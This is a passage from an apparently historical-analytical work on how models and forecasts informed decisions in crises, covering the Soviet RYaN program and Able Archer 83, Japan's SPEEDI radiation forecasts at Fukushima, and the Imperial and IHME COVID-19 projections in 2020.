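The program continued after the fear that had produced it faded. The Stasi's files contain monthly RYaN summaries from August 1986 to April 1989, including one from September 1987 that lists the elimination of intermediate-range missiles under a heading about signs of a sudden nuclear attack. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, closed RYaN in November 1991. He recalled that by then it produced only regular reports that nobody intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

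### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. They did this every year, but the 1983 exercise used new procedures and simulated a move from normal readiness through each stage of alert. In the scenario, the Soviet bloc had invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

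US-Soviet relations were already very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed, probably wrongly, that the missiles could reach Moscow. Andropov was seriously ill and had not appeared in public since August.

According to the Board, Soviet and allied forces reacted on an unprecedented scale. They flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, placed air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and carried nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. No alert had taken place at American bases, but Gordievsky said that KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting one and suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

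General Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw that Soviet air forces had raised their alert and recommended that American forces not respond in kind. The Board called his recommendation lucky because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The Board considered these estimates overconfident and wanted analysts to compare the risks of rival explanations. It had no doubt that the Able Archer exercise worried the Soviets, but found the depth of that worry "difficult to gauge" and acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

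### The case against the war scare

Miles argues that RYaN could not have raised the alarm in November 1983 because it was still a research project. The KGB had assigned it to a research institute rather than an operational department. An East German military document from February 1983 calls it a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation" into the use of computers in intelligence analysis. Until early 1985, officials regularly described it as a "problem" to solve.

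A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterparts that the KGB had yet to make the central decisions. It had filled seven binders with possible indicators but, as Colom Piella explains, had not decided which to use, how to weigh them, where to process the data or who would lead the project. A version of the catalog survives from November 1984, but Miles dates the final list of 292 indicators to 1986. The Stasi did not order its units to begin systematic collection until February 1985. A year later it could cover 226 of the indicators, some only partly, and officials still considered the technology too poor to guide decisions.

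The East Germans also had doubts about the idea itself. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, thought an early list of indicators was too narrow. Markus Wolf, his foreign intelligence chief, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". After talks with the KGB in August 1984, Wolf wrote that the services needed to know the actual situation, not just the picture the indicators gave. The record of those talks also mentions the danger of being deceived by faulty signs.

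Miles then turns to how Soviet and allied officials saw the exercise.

- **They knew the script.** An East German military report described the scenario beforehand. It explained that the nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation.
- **They had other sources.** Rupp reported that NATO was not preparing for war. A Soviet General Staff officer said that his side monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognize a real release order.
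- **They showed little interest afterward.** The Czechoslovak military intelligence report spent barely more than a page on Able Archer.
- **The Politburo did not treat it as a crisis.** It had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down. At its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to his attention.

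Miles adds that in September Soviet officers had quickly accepted Petrov's judgement that the satellite alarm was false, which one would not expect from people who thought an attack was imminent. He traces the war-scare story mainly to Gordievsky, who told it in several books. No historian has found the urgent telegram, and Miles thinks Gordievsky may have misread a routine report of rumors.

Colom Piella proposes that the model of the correlation of forces belonged to the Ministry of Defense, and that the KGB was developing a separate computer system to process RYaN's indicators. He suggests that Gordievsky confused the two and that American officials repeated his mistake. Colom Piella acknowledges that the German files cannot confirm this. His argument that RYaN began years after the model entered service is also weak, because elsewhere he dates the beginning of both to 1979.

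Scoring the balance of power and sorting reports of warning signs are different tasks, even if he is wrong about who owned the computers. The Stasi files show that the indicator system was unfinished in 1983, but not that the model of the correlation of forces was also unfinished, so they do not contradict most of the Board's description of that model.

Officers could send alarming cables without a finished computer system. Kryuchkov told Wolf in October 1983 that some KGB officers abroad already had to report on the indicators every two weeks. Colom Piella suggests that the KGB may have wanted these reports to develop and test its list of indicators. That may partly explain them, but the February instructions told officers to watch continually for an actual attack.

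### The National Security Archive's case

The National Security Archive made the opposing case in 2018, two years before Miles's article, in response to earlier skeptics. It tried to show, without relying on Gordievsky, that the fear was real. Andropov's two 1981 speeches show that the KGB was searching for signs of an attack, although neither uses the name RYaN.

The Archive's evidence about Able Archer is less direct. On 19 November 1983 the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in Pravda that NATO exercises were becoming harder to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. He named Autumn Forge 83, the much larger series of exercises that ended with Able Archer. Ustinov was campaigning against American missiles, so his public complaint could be propaganda. The Archive therefore puts weight on a confidential Soviet military journal, which repeated the warning in February 1984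 and discussed Able Archer by name. The journal attributed a similar observation about the 1983 exercises to "Western military observers". The Archive thinks this attribution may have let a Soviet author criticize his own side safely.

The Archive also offers an explanation for Soviet officials' silence. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior General Staff officer in 1983, did not remember Able Archer by name, but he considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises, so an interviewer who asks only about "Able Archer" may get a misleading no. As for the Politburo's minutes, the Archive points out that Andropov was governing from his hospital bed and summoned advisers there. Miles replies that Andropov's security staff said no emergency visits took place, and that people who would have known of such talks later denied them.

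Both sides cite some of the same witnesses, and the fuller quotations tend to be less reassuring. Miles quotes Andropov telling Mielke in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. In the Archive's version, Andropov then adds, "Maybe I am wrong." Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, said the Soviets knew NATO was only holding an exercise. The Archive includes his next remark, that they could not completely rule out a strike. He also recalled that missile units went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff was in a protected command post at the height of the exercise.

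Miles considers the alert a normal response to a large NATO exercise. His best argument is that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise scenario turned to nuclear weapons, when a fearful government would have been most watchful. But the dates are uncertain. The Board wrote only that the alert had ended by 11 November, and reported that Soviet air units suspended ordinary flights until the 10th. Miles elsewhere describes the scenario as involving nuclear use throughout 7 to 11 November.

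### How far the evidence goes

The evidence does not support the claim that Able Archer nearly caused a nuclear war. The Archive agrees that there is no sign of an imminent Soviet launch. Miles overstates the opposite case when he writes that Soviet leaders paid no attention to the exercise, since Ustinov complained in print about the wider series eight days after Able Archer ended. Most likely, Soviet commanders recognized an exercise, took some precautions in case they were wrong, and stood down when nothing happened. How worried they were is still unknown.

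There is even less evidence that Soviet leaders over-trusted the computer model. They had reasons to fear the United States independent of its scores, such as new American missiles and memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. A 1988 American intelligence estimate judged that the order to collect signs of an attack came from political concern at the top, not just from the intelligence services. Colom Piella also raises the possibility that Andropov used the American threat to win support from the military and from hard-liners in the Politburo, in which case his public alarm is weak evidence of what he believed.

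The timing also counts against the model's influence. By 1984 it reportedly put the Soviet Union at 45, only five points above the critical threshold, so leaders who took the score seriously should have been very frightened that year. Soviet forces held unusually large exercises in the spring, but by midyear KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that headquarters was losing interest in the threat of a surprise attack. In January 1985 the two governments returned to arms-control negotiations. This comparison is rough because the Board does not say which month the model reached 45. The monthly reports to the Politburo and any record of its members' responses would be much better evidence, but the Soviet files on RYaN are still classified.

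## The radiation forecast that was not used at Fukushima

SPEEDI, Japan's radiation forecasting system, had no influence on the first evacuation orders at Fukushima in March 2011, because nobody mentioned it in the meetings where ministers decided on the evacuations. The official inquiries disagree about how much its absence mattered.

The government's investigation committee, ICANPS, interviewed 772 people, including mayors and residents, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). The committee's findings are the main evidence for what officials did with the forecasts.

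### What the emergency manual expected

SPEEDI combines weather data, terrain and an estimate of how much radioactivity will escape from a plant, called the source term, to calculate how much radioactive material will be in the surrounding air and what dose people there would receive. It draws the results as contour lines on a map. A second system, ERSS, was supposed to predict the source term from reactor readings.

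ICANPS's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* describes the procedure in Japan's emergency manual. NISA, the nuclear regulator at the time, would start ERSS and pass the source term to the education ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI. The ministry would send SPEEDI's maps to NISA, the prefecture, an advisory body called the Nuclear Safety Commission, and a local emergency headquarters near the plant. Officials would use the maps as a basis for deciding how to protect residents. They had practiced this in a 2008 drill in Fukushima.

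A drill cannot show whether the predicted doses would be right. Chino points out that nobody has verified that ERSS and SPEEDI together would produce reliable dose estimates, even when both are working.

### Hourly maps and circular zones

On 11 March the earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a device that relayed reactor data to ERSS stopped. When workers installed the device in November 2010, the cable to its backup battery was too short, and nobody returned to finish the job. ICANPS identified this as part of the cause in its final report. The battery might have lasted only about two hours anyway, and the government's own data line also failed on the afternoon of 11 March.

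SPEEDI's operators therefore fell back on the arbitrary unit release described earlier, one becquerel per hour, and began producing hourly maps at 16:49. The education ministry, NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency received them. The local headquarters got faxes by satellite telephone, and the prefectural government got emails from the night of 12 March.

Only the prefecture's radiation monitoring center used these maps in those first days, to decide where to take measurements. It had received one set by email at about 23:00 on 11 March. The other recipients thought maps without real doses were no help in planning an evacuation.

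Officials also ran the model using guesses for the source term. NISA ordered 45 of these runs by 15 March, the education ministry 38 by 16 March, and the Nuclear Safety Commission one. Before dawn on 12 March, NISA sent its first results to the Prime Minister's Office with a warning that they were unreliable. Staff there filed them as reference material and did not tell Prime Minister Naoto Kan about them.

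Under the manual, the local headquarters was supposed to draft evacuation orders, but the earthquake had crippled its communications. Ministers decided on the orders at the Prime Minister's Office instead, with advice from NISA, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Nobody from the education ministry was there to bring up SPEEDI. The ministers set the evacuation zones as circles around the plant. They took the 3 km radius from international guidance and past drills, and the 10 km radius from Japan's own planning zone. They chose 20 km after a hydrogen explosion at one of the reactors.

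| Order | Area | Where SPEEDI's hourly maps sent the plume |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors out to 10 km | Out to sea until 05:00 |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west, and northwest to north by 18:00 |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until 10:00 the next day |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Southwest until noon, west to northwest from 13:00 to 02:00, then south to southeast |

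Most towns learned of the evacuation orders from television. The orders told people to leave an area but not which direction to go, so mayors had to choose.

### The people of Namie

On 12 March the town of Namie moved its offices and many residents to its northwestern district of Tsushima, more than 20 km from the plant. On the morning of 15 March the mayor decided to move everyone again, to the city of Nihonmatsu, about 50 km from the plant. At 09:00, instruments near the plant's main gate measured 11,930 microsieverts per hour, a sign of a large release. From early afternoon the hourly maps showed the plume moving west to northwest. ICANPS concluded that residents who left at about 15:00 or later had probably traveled in the same direction as the plume.

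Many people from the city of Minamisoma, north of the plant, did the same. The road south passed close to the reactors, and they assumed that the earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the road north, so they drove inland through the village of Iitate. That night a monitoring car in Namie measured 330 microsieverts per hour. At that rate, a person outdoors would receive 20 millisieverts in about two and a half days. The government later told people to move out of areas where they would receive that dose in a year.

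The missing forecasts could have helped Namie's residents mainly with the timing and route of their second move, out of Tsushima. The lack of maps does not explain why the residents were in Tsushima. According to Chino, the hourly maps covered only the next two hours, so on 12 March they could not have shown the wind of 15 March. The mayor's decision to leave Tsushima was sound, since the government later ordered the evacuation of all of Namie outside the 20 km circle.

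Nobody has a good measure of the harm. In late March, officials tested children's thyroid glands in Iwaki, Kawamata and Iitate and found none above the screening level. These results are reassuring for those three places, but the tests did not cover Namie.

### What a map without doses can show

A simple formula shows why a run with a made-up release can still be useful. If $Q$ is the amount released per hour and $k$ is the dose a person would receive for each unit released per hour, the person's dose is

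$$D = Q \times k$$

SPEEDI calculates $k$ from the weather and terrain. If the release is steady, an official comparing two plans, A and B, does not need $Q$, because it cancels:

$$\frac{D_A}{D_B} = \frac{k_A}{k_B}$$

An example with invented exposure numbers shows the choice for a family in Minamisoma on the afternoon of 15 March. If they leave at 15:00 on the road through Iitate, they drive under the plume and get 6 units. If they stay indoors overnight, they get 1 unit, and driving over contaminated ground the next morning adds 2. Waiting halves their dose whatever the size of the release, so they can choose knowing only the plume's direction and timing.

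The plume's direction alone could also have misled people. At 13:00 on 12 March, the map showed the plume going south. A mayor who trusted it might have sent residents north by car along the coast. The explosion came at 15:36, after the wind had begun to turn. By 17:00 a monitoring post 3.9 km north-northwest of the plant measured 904 microsieverts per hour, and between 19:00 and 20:00 radiation rose in the direction of Minamisoma. Evacuees stuck in traffic on that road could have been caught in a much larger release than the one they had fled. $Q$ does not cancel here, because it rose sharply after the mayor would have chosen the route.

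The size of the release also matters when the alternative to radiation is some other danger. Suppose the map puts a hospital directly under the plume. If the patients would receive 1 millisievert, moving the bedridden ones is probably worse than leaving them where they are. If they would receive 500, they should be moved. The unit-release map is identical in both cases, so it can't settle the decision. The danger of moving people was real at Fukushima. Soldiers drove patients from Futaba Hospital, near the plant, for more than five hours to a high school gymnasium.

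### Seven weeks to publish

Reporters asked the education ministry for SPEEDI's results on 15 March. The next day ministry officials agreed among themselves that the Nuclear Safety Commission should run the system and publish its output. They told the commission, which took this to mean only that it could now order its own runs. ICANPS initially reported that someone at the ministry's meeting on the 15th had warned that publication could cause unnecessary confusion, but withdrew this in its final report because others who were there effectively denied it.

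The commission meanwhile estimated the missing source term, $Q$, by dividing the radiation measured at a place by the amount that the unit-release run gave for the same place. The resulting map, produced on 23 March, showed that infants in some areas outside the evacuation zone, to the northwest and south, might have received thyroid doses above 100 millisieverts, the threshold for giving out iodine tablets. The estimate used data from only three locations and assumed that a child had been outdoors 24 hours a day. Officials did not widen the zone, but they published the map that evening and ordered the thyroid tests.

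By mid-April the agencies had almost agreed to disclose the unit-release maps on request and to withhold the runs based on guessed releases, because they thought those runs would confuse people. On 25 April the Chief Cabinet Secretary, Yukio Edano, told them to publish everything, and they finished by 3 May. In a July 2012 report, the education ministry was still defending its decision to withhold the forecasts, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012).

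SPEEDI did contribute to one evacuation. In April, when the government mapped areas where people might receive 20 millisieverts in a year, it used SPEEDI to estimate doses for the days before measurements began. It then told residents of those areas, including Iitate and the rest of Namie, to leave within about a month.

### Where the inquiries disagree

ICANPS's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* argues that if officials had distributed the unit-release maps, towns and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to leave. For 15 March, it suggests that people could have stayed indoors until about 07:00 the next day, when the plume was forecast to head out to sea. Chino notes that an independent commission and the government's own report to the International Atomic Energy Agency also held that officials should have used SPEEDI in the evacuation. The parliamentary commission disagreed,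 concluding that SPEEDI's predictions were of limited use for evacuation decisions and that Japan should improve its emergency monitoring instead.

The parliamentary commission's argument is stronger for the first three evacuation orders. During most of the hours after each order, the maps showed the plume going out to sea, so people could leave in any direction on land. Even ICANPS conceded in its interim report that the ministers would presumably have chosen the same distances if someone had told them about SPEEDI.

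The afternoon of 12 March is an exception. TEPCO was about to vent one of the reactors, releasing gas to lower the pressure. NISA asked SPEEDI's operators where the gas would go, and by 13:42 NISA had a map showing it would move toward a district of Futaba, the town next to the plant. At 15:00 a monitoring post there measured 1,590 microsieverts per hour, while people from the area were still evacuating. A warning could have helped them, but only if it had reached them within about an hour.

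ICANPS has the stronger argument about 15 March, although it relies partly on hindsight. ICANPS combined hourly maps that each forecast only two hours ahead, so nobody reading them that afternoon could have known that the wind would be favorable at 07:00. But at 02:32 the local headquarters received a 24-hour forecast showing that radiation would rise northwest of the plant in the evening, and at 06:51 NISA received the map of ground contamination that later proved roughly right. These were good enough to warn people against driving northwest that evening.

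Officials also had reason at the time to think such maps were usable. The Nuclear Safety Commission's monitoring guideline explained how to use SPEEDI without a source term, though the agencies had never agreed whether this applied to evacuations. NISA was right to distrust the doses calculated from its guessed releases, but the agencies also distrusted the plume directions SPEEDI predicted, and by 15 March they were making too little use of the model.

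### Japan's later decision to do without forecasts

In 2016 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA, decided that Japan would not use SPEEDI to choose protective measures. Evacuations would depend on the condition of the plant and on measured radiation. The regulator argued that forecasts were unreliable and that evacuating people based on an uncertain one could cause confusion and expose them to more radiation.

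Municipalities with nuclear plants asked to keep the forecasts. The government replied that it did not rule out their use, as long as local governments took responsibility. The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) calls this arrangement abnormal and argues that the regulator has not met its legal responsibilities. The council, Japan's national academy, wants the regulator to use forecasts together with measurements, bring in specialists, and revise its guidelines to make clear who is responsible. It also wants governments to hold drills using current forecasting methods. It says relying on measurements alone appears to depart from international practice. The opinion came from a subcommittee of earth and planetary scientists, who might be expected to value forecasts in their own field.

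The regulator's fear is reasonable, given the wind shift of 12 March and SPEEDI's poor results in near-calm air. But measurements also failed in 2011. The earthquake and tsunami disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts or their data links, and some monitoring cars got flat tires or ran out of fuel. A working post also can't detect a plume until it arrives.

Keeping people indoors first would avoid some of this trouble, and it needs no forecast. ICANPS's advice for 15 March begins with the same step. But people cannot stay indoors for long. Within days of the 2011 order, shops in the 20 to 30 km zone were closing and fewer trucks were bringing supplies, so the authorities in Minamisoma chartered buses to take residents out. Scheduling such buses requires knowing where the wind will blow over the next few hours, which measurements alone cannot show. Under the current policy, a local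 government that wants to use a forecast must do so on its own responsibility. In 2011 the mayors also had to decide for themselves, without the forecast maps.

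## Epidemic models in the decisions of 2020

During the Fukushima disaster, nobody brought the radiation forecast to the meetings where ministers chose the evacuation zones. Epidemic modelers had much better access to the British government in 2020. A committee called SPI-M-O compared results from several universities and passed them to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose two chairs briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson. On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a simulation in which an unchecked epidemic killed 510,000 people in Great Britain. Johnson announced a lockdown a week later.

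Some critics of that decision say ministers relied too heavily on a computer model that left out social and economic costs. Others, including the official inquiry, say ministers had sound warnings for weeks and acted on them too late. Both complaints depend partly on how much the model added to what ministers could have learned without it.

### Half a million deaths from one equation

The reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of people infected by one infectious person. Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for its value at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune. The simplest epidemic model divides the population into people who can still catch the disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered and are immune. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. As immunity spreads, each infectious person finds fewer people to infect, so $R$ falls.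 It reaches 1 once a share $1 - 1/R_0$ of the population has caught the disease, which is 58% if $R_0$ is 2.4. New infections then decline, but the many people who are infectious then still infect others, so the final share infected is higher.

To find that total, let $z$ be the share of people who catch the disease sooner or later. If each of them has $R_0$ contacts close enough to pass it on, and those contacts fall on people at random, the average person receives $R_0 z$ of them. The chance of receiving none is $e^{-R_0 z}$, and only people who receive none escape. Therefore

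$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

Repeated guessing solves this. With $R_0 = 2.4$, putting 0.50 into the right-hand side gives 0.70. Putting 0.70 back in gives 0.81, and further rounds give 0.86, 0.87 and eventually 0.88. So about 88% of people catch the disease. If it kills 0.9% of them in a country of 66 million, the number of deaths is

$$66{,}000{,}000 \times 0.88 \times 0.009 \approx 520{,}000$$

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used the same $R_0$ and death rate and estimated 510,000 deaths for Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland. The close match with 520,000 is slightly lucky. Only 81% of people in the simulation caught the virus, probably because they kept meeting the same relatives, classmates and colleagues, whom they could not infect twice. With a death rate of 0.9%, infecting 81% of about 65 million people would cause roughly 475,000 deaths, so something else,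 perhaps rounding or the ages of the people infected, must account for the rest of the 510,000. But the difference between 475,000 and 520,000 deaths would not have changed any minister's decision.

Ben Warner, a data adviser in Downing Street, made much the same point in written evidence to the Covid Inquiry. Simmons's *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown’s dodgy models* quotes him on the choice between slowing the epidemic and stopping it: "Simple calculations allow for reasonable approximations of the outcome."

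### What the simulation added

The Imperial team adapted a program it had built years earlier for pandemic influenza. The program used census and commuting data to place simulated people on a map of the country and assign them to households, schools and workplaces. In the simulation, about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

This let the team represent a policy as a change in who met whom. General social distancing, for instance, cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%, and raised contacts at home by 25%. The team also had to guess how many people would comply, and assumed that 70% of households would isolate someone with symptoms and 50% would accept two weeks of quarantine for the whole household.

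The table shows the main results for Great Britain with $R_0$ at 2.4. In the last two rows, distancing switches on when weekly critical-care cases pass 100 and off when they fall to 25.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak need for critical-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behavior | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Best "mitigation": isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s, for a few months | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
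| "Suppression": isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 87,000 over two years | About twice capacity |
| The same, with schools and universities closed too | 13,000 over two years | About a third of capacity |

The simple model explains some of this. Measures that slow an epidemic and then end must leave about 58% of people immune, or infections will climb again. If everyone runs the same risk of infection, reaching that level would mean about 350,000 deaths. Mitigation can lead to fewer deaths only by keeping the virus away from old people while younger people become immune.

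The simulation was more useful for comparing particular measures. Surprisingly, adding school closures to the best mitigation package increased the final death toll. The package alone cut deaths by 49%, but with school closures it cut them by only 29% at the lowest trigger for acting. With schools closed, fewer people caught the virus during the three months of measures, so more were left to catch it afterward.

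Ferguson and colleagues were open about what they had left out. They said people were unlikely to carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died, and that they had not considered economic or ethical implications. They also warned that distancing would have to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more, and that nobody knew whether a society could sustain this.

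### What ministers heard before Report 9

The government already knew about the possible death toll. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, found that all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of people caught the virus (Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on its publication). SAGE's minutes for 27 February list both that figure and a death rate of 1%, which together imply about 530,000 deaths. Hallett calls February "a lost month".

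Part of the explanation is that a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst that could realistically happen without countermeasures, is easy to dismiss as improbable. In this case, the modelers expected something close to it if nobody acted. The advice also contained two assumptions that made waiting look sensible.

SAGE's minutes for 13 March record unanimous agreement that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause another peak later. The same logic appears in Report 9, where a more successful temporary suppression leads to a larger epidemic after it ends, because fewer people are immune. This follows if nothing improves in the meantime, but doctors got better at treating the disease, and vaccination began in December. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimate that the share of infected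 people who died in England fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave. The advisers were right that a second wave would come, but a model with a fixed death rate and no vaccine cannot show the benefit of catching the virus later rather than sooner.

The other assumption was that people would tire of restrictions, so the government should save the strictest ones for when they would do the most good. In her full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) cites this idea of "behavioural fatigue" as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable. Several teams of behavioral advisers were working in government at the time, and SAGE's own team was underused.

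The modelers were also slow to examine a lockdown. John Edmunds, a modeler at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the inquiry that he had not known whether ministers would accept a measure that radical, so his committee spent less time on it in early March than it should have. Ministers had not told the modelers what they would rule out, and as a result the lockdown they eventually chose was one of the least studied options.

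The worst error was in timing. Report 9 assumed an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next. With $R_0$ at 2.4, infections double roughly every five days and grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Knock and colleagues later put $R_0$ at 2.8, at which infections double in under four and a half days and grow ninefold in two weeks. The change barely affects the final toll, raising the share of people who would catch the virus from 88% to 92%, but it brings the crisis forward. Britain also had more infections to begin with than anyone realized. Ferguson told members of Parliament in June that his team had "underestimated how far into the epidemic" the country was, according to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths* (2020). Few people were being tested, and *Chapter 5*, the UK government's account of pandemic modeling, describes the early evidence as sparse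 and messy.

### How far Report 9 changed the decision

Johnson asked the public to avoid non-essential contact on 16 March, the day Report 9 came out. The published version therefore cannot have persuaded him, although many accounts say the government abandoned its plan after reading it that day. Earlier drafts and briefings could have persuaded him. Science|Business reports that a document of 12 March had already warned of up to 250,000 deaths.

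Ferguson and colleagues write that they reached their conclusion only in the previous few days. Two pieces of evidence from outside the simulation had changed. Experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated need for critical care, and the National Health Service had become more certain about how many beds it could add. Together, these changes showed that demand under mitigation would exceed hospital capacity many times over.

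Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, told the inquiry that models did not play a big part in the move toward lockdown, according to Simmons. Cummings has said that he and a few colleagues, including Warner, pushed for the change of plan after the evidence alarmed them, which gives him a reason to play down the modelers' role. The Imperial team had the opposite incentive when it wrote that its results had informed policy in recent weeks. The modeled hospital figures probably hastened the switch from slowing the epidemic to suppressing it. They mattered because other evidence, including television pictures of Italian wards, supported the same conclusion. The report had less influence on the step from voluntary measures to a compulsory lockdown a week later. Its suppression package did not include ordering people to stay away from work.

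Ministers' understanding is harder to judge. Hallett quotes the diary of Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Vallance wrote in June that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and in July that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Those entries come months after the lockdown, when Johnson had already sat through many briefings. A leader who does not grasp doubling will not see why a week's delay matters, which is a different failing from trusting a model too much. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, said that many other ministers also lacked confidence with technical material.

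### Tests of the Imperial code

When the lockdown began, outsiders could not inspect the program behind Report 9. Ferguson wrote on Twitter that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, written more than 13 years earlier. His team published a version in late April, after professional programmers helped tidy it. Software engineers then complained that it was badly structured, had few automated tests, and could produce different results when run twice from the same starting point.

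The last complaint was less serious than it sounds. The simulation uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, so its users expect runs to differ and average the results of many. But mistakes are harder to find if the same random numbers don't give the same result. Critics were also right to want the code published before a government relied on it.

In *CovidSim Report 9*, Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released the files needed to regenerate the report's tables. Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran them and issued a certificate confirming that he could reproduce the results, with mostly small differences. His check rules out invented or mistyped numbers, but it cannot show that the assumptions were right.

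*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested the program's assumptions by varying them. It found that 19 of the 940 input parameters influenced the results most, and that a handful, including how long people take to become infectious and how well distancing works, drove most of the variation in deaths. Uncertainty in the inputs could grow threefold in the output. Report 9 had varied $R_0$, the death rate and the triggers for action, and found that its ranking of policies held. It had not varied most of the other influential inputs, so its projected death tolls under suppression looked far more exact than they were. Raising $R_0$ only from 2.0 to 2.6, the range Report 9 used, increased the toll under the strictest policy from 8,300 to 16,000 at the same trigger.

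The case for suppression was more robust than those death tolls. For every value of $R_0$ it included, the report projected at least 410,000 deaths if no measures were taken, and the simple equation gives a similar answer without code.

### The curve that fell as fast as it rose

In the United States, the White House relied partly on a model that did not simulate infections. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published the model's first forecast on 26 March 2020. It predicted about 81,000 American deaths over the following four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000.

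The institute took the running total of deaths in each state and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\alpha(t-\beta)\big)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the final number of deaths, $\beta$ the date when daily deaths peak, and $\alpha$ the speed of the rise. The erf function makes deaths per day follow a bell curve. Few states had passed their peak, so most states' own data could not determine when it would come. The institute therefore used data from places where deaths had already peaked, at first only the Chinese city of Wuhan, which had imposed one of the strictest lockdowns in the world.

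A bell curve is symmetrical, so the model had to predict that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. Suppose daily deaths climb from 500 to a peak of 2,000 in two weeks. On the curve, they fall back to 500 two weeks after the peak and to 8 two weeks after that. In a model of transmission, the speed of the fall depends on $R$. If each infection leads to the next after 6.5 days and measures hold $R$ at 0.9, deaths take nearly three months to drop from 2,000 to 500. The data from March and April gave the institute no evidence that American states would match Wuhan.

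On 8 April the institute lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August. The country passed that number before the end of April and had more than 150,000 deaths by early August. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, scored the early predictions state by state. The institute gave a range for each day's deaths that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. For predictions one day ahead, the true number fell outside the range as much as 70% of the time. Later updates did better on this test, but mainly because the institute had widened its ranges.

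In early May the institute added a transmission model, and its forecast for August jumped to about 134,000 deaths, much closer to the actual toll. Forecasters also found that combining many teams' models gave steadier forecasts than most single models did.

It is unclear whether the low forecast changed American policy. President Trump repeated a figure of 50,000 to 60,000 deaths in April as he pressed states to reopen. But he had said on 24 March, two days before the first IHME forecast, that he wanted the country open by Easter, so the forecast may have helped him defend a decision he already favored. At the end of March he had extended the national distancing guidelines by a month, after advisers showed him projections that included Imperial's figure of 2.2 million American deaths if no measures were taken. The extension is better evidence that projections influenced him, because it went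 against his stated wish to reopen by Easter.

### Checking a projection that people acted on

Ferguson projected 510,000 deaths if nobody changed their behavior. People did change their behavior, and the low toll is little evidence for or against his projection, though by 2021 it was common to hear that he had been wrong. Deaths should have come in far below 510,000 if the projection was sound and the lockdown worked, but also if the projection was wildly exaggerated. By the odds formula used earlier for missile alarms, an observation about equally likely in both cases barely changes the odds.

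Researchers can check a projection's inputs afterward, and two inputs to Imperial's Report 9 were a little too optimistic. Its death rate of 0.9% was slightly below the 1.00% that Knock and colleagues later estimated for the start of the epidemic in England, and its $R_0$ of 2.4 was below their range of 2.5 to 3.3.

Researchers can also run a model with the policy a government adopted and compare the result with events. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, did this with the Imperial code and found that it would have forecast the first wave well if the Imperial team had started with an $R_0$ of about 3.5. They chose that value knowing the outcome, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance. After the lockdown started, Ferguson did make such a forecast, of between 7,000 and 20,000 deaths, according to Science|Business.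 It was too low, as Knock and colleagues put first-wave deaths at 48,600 in England alone.

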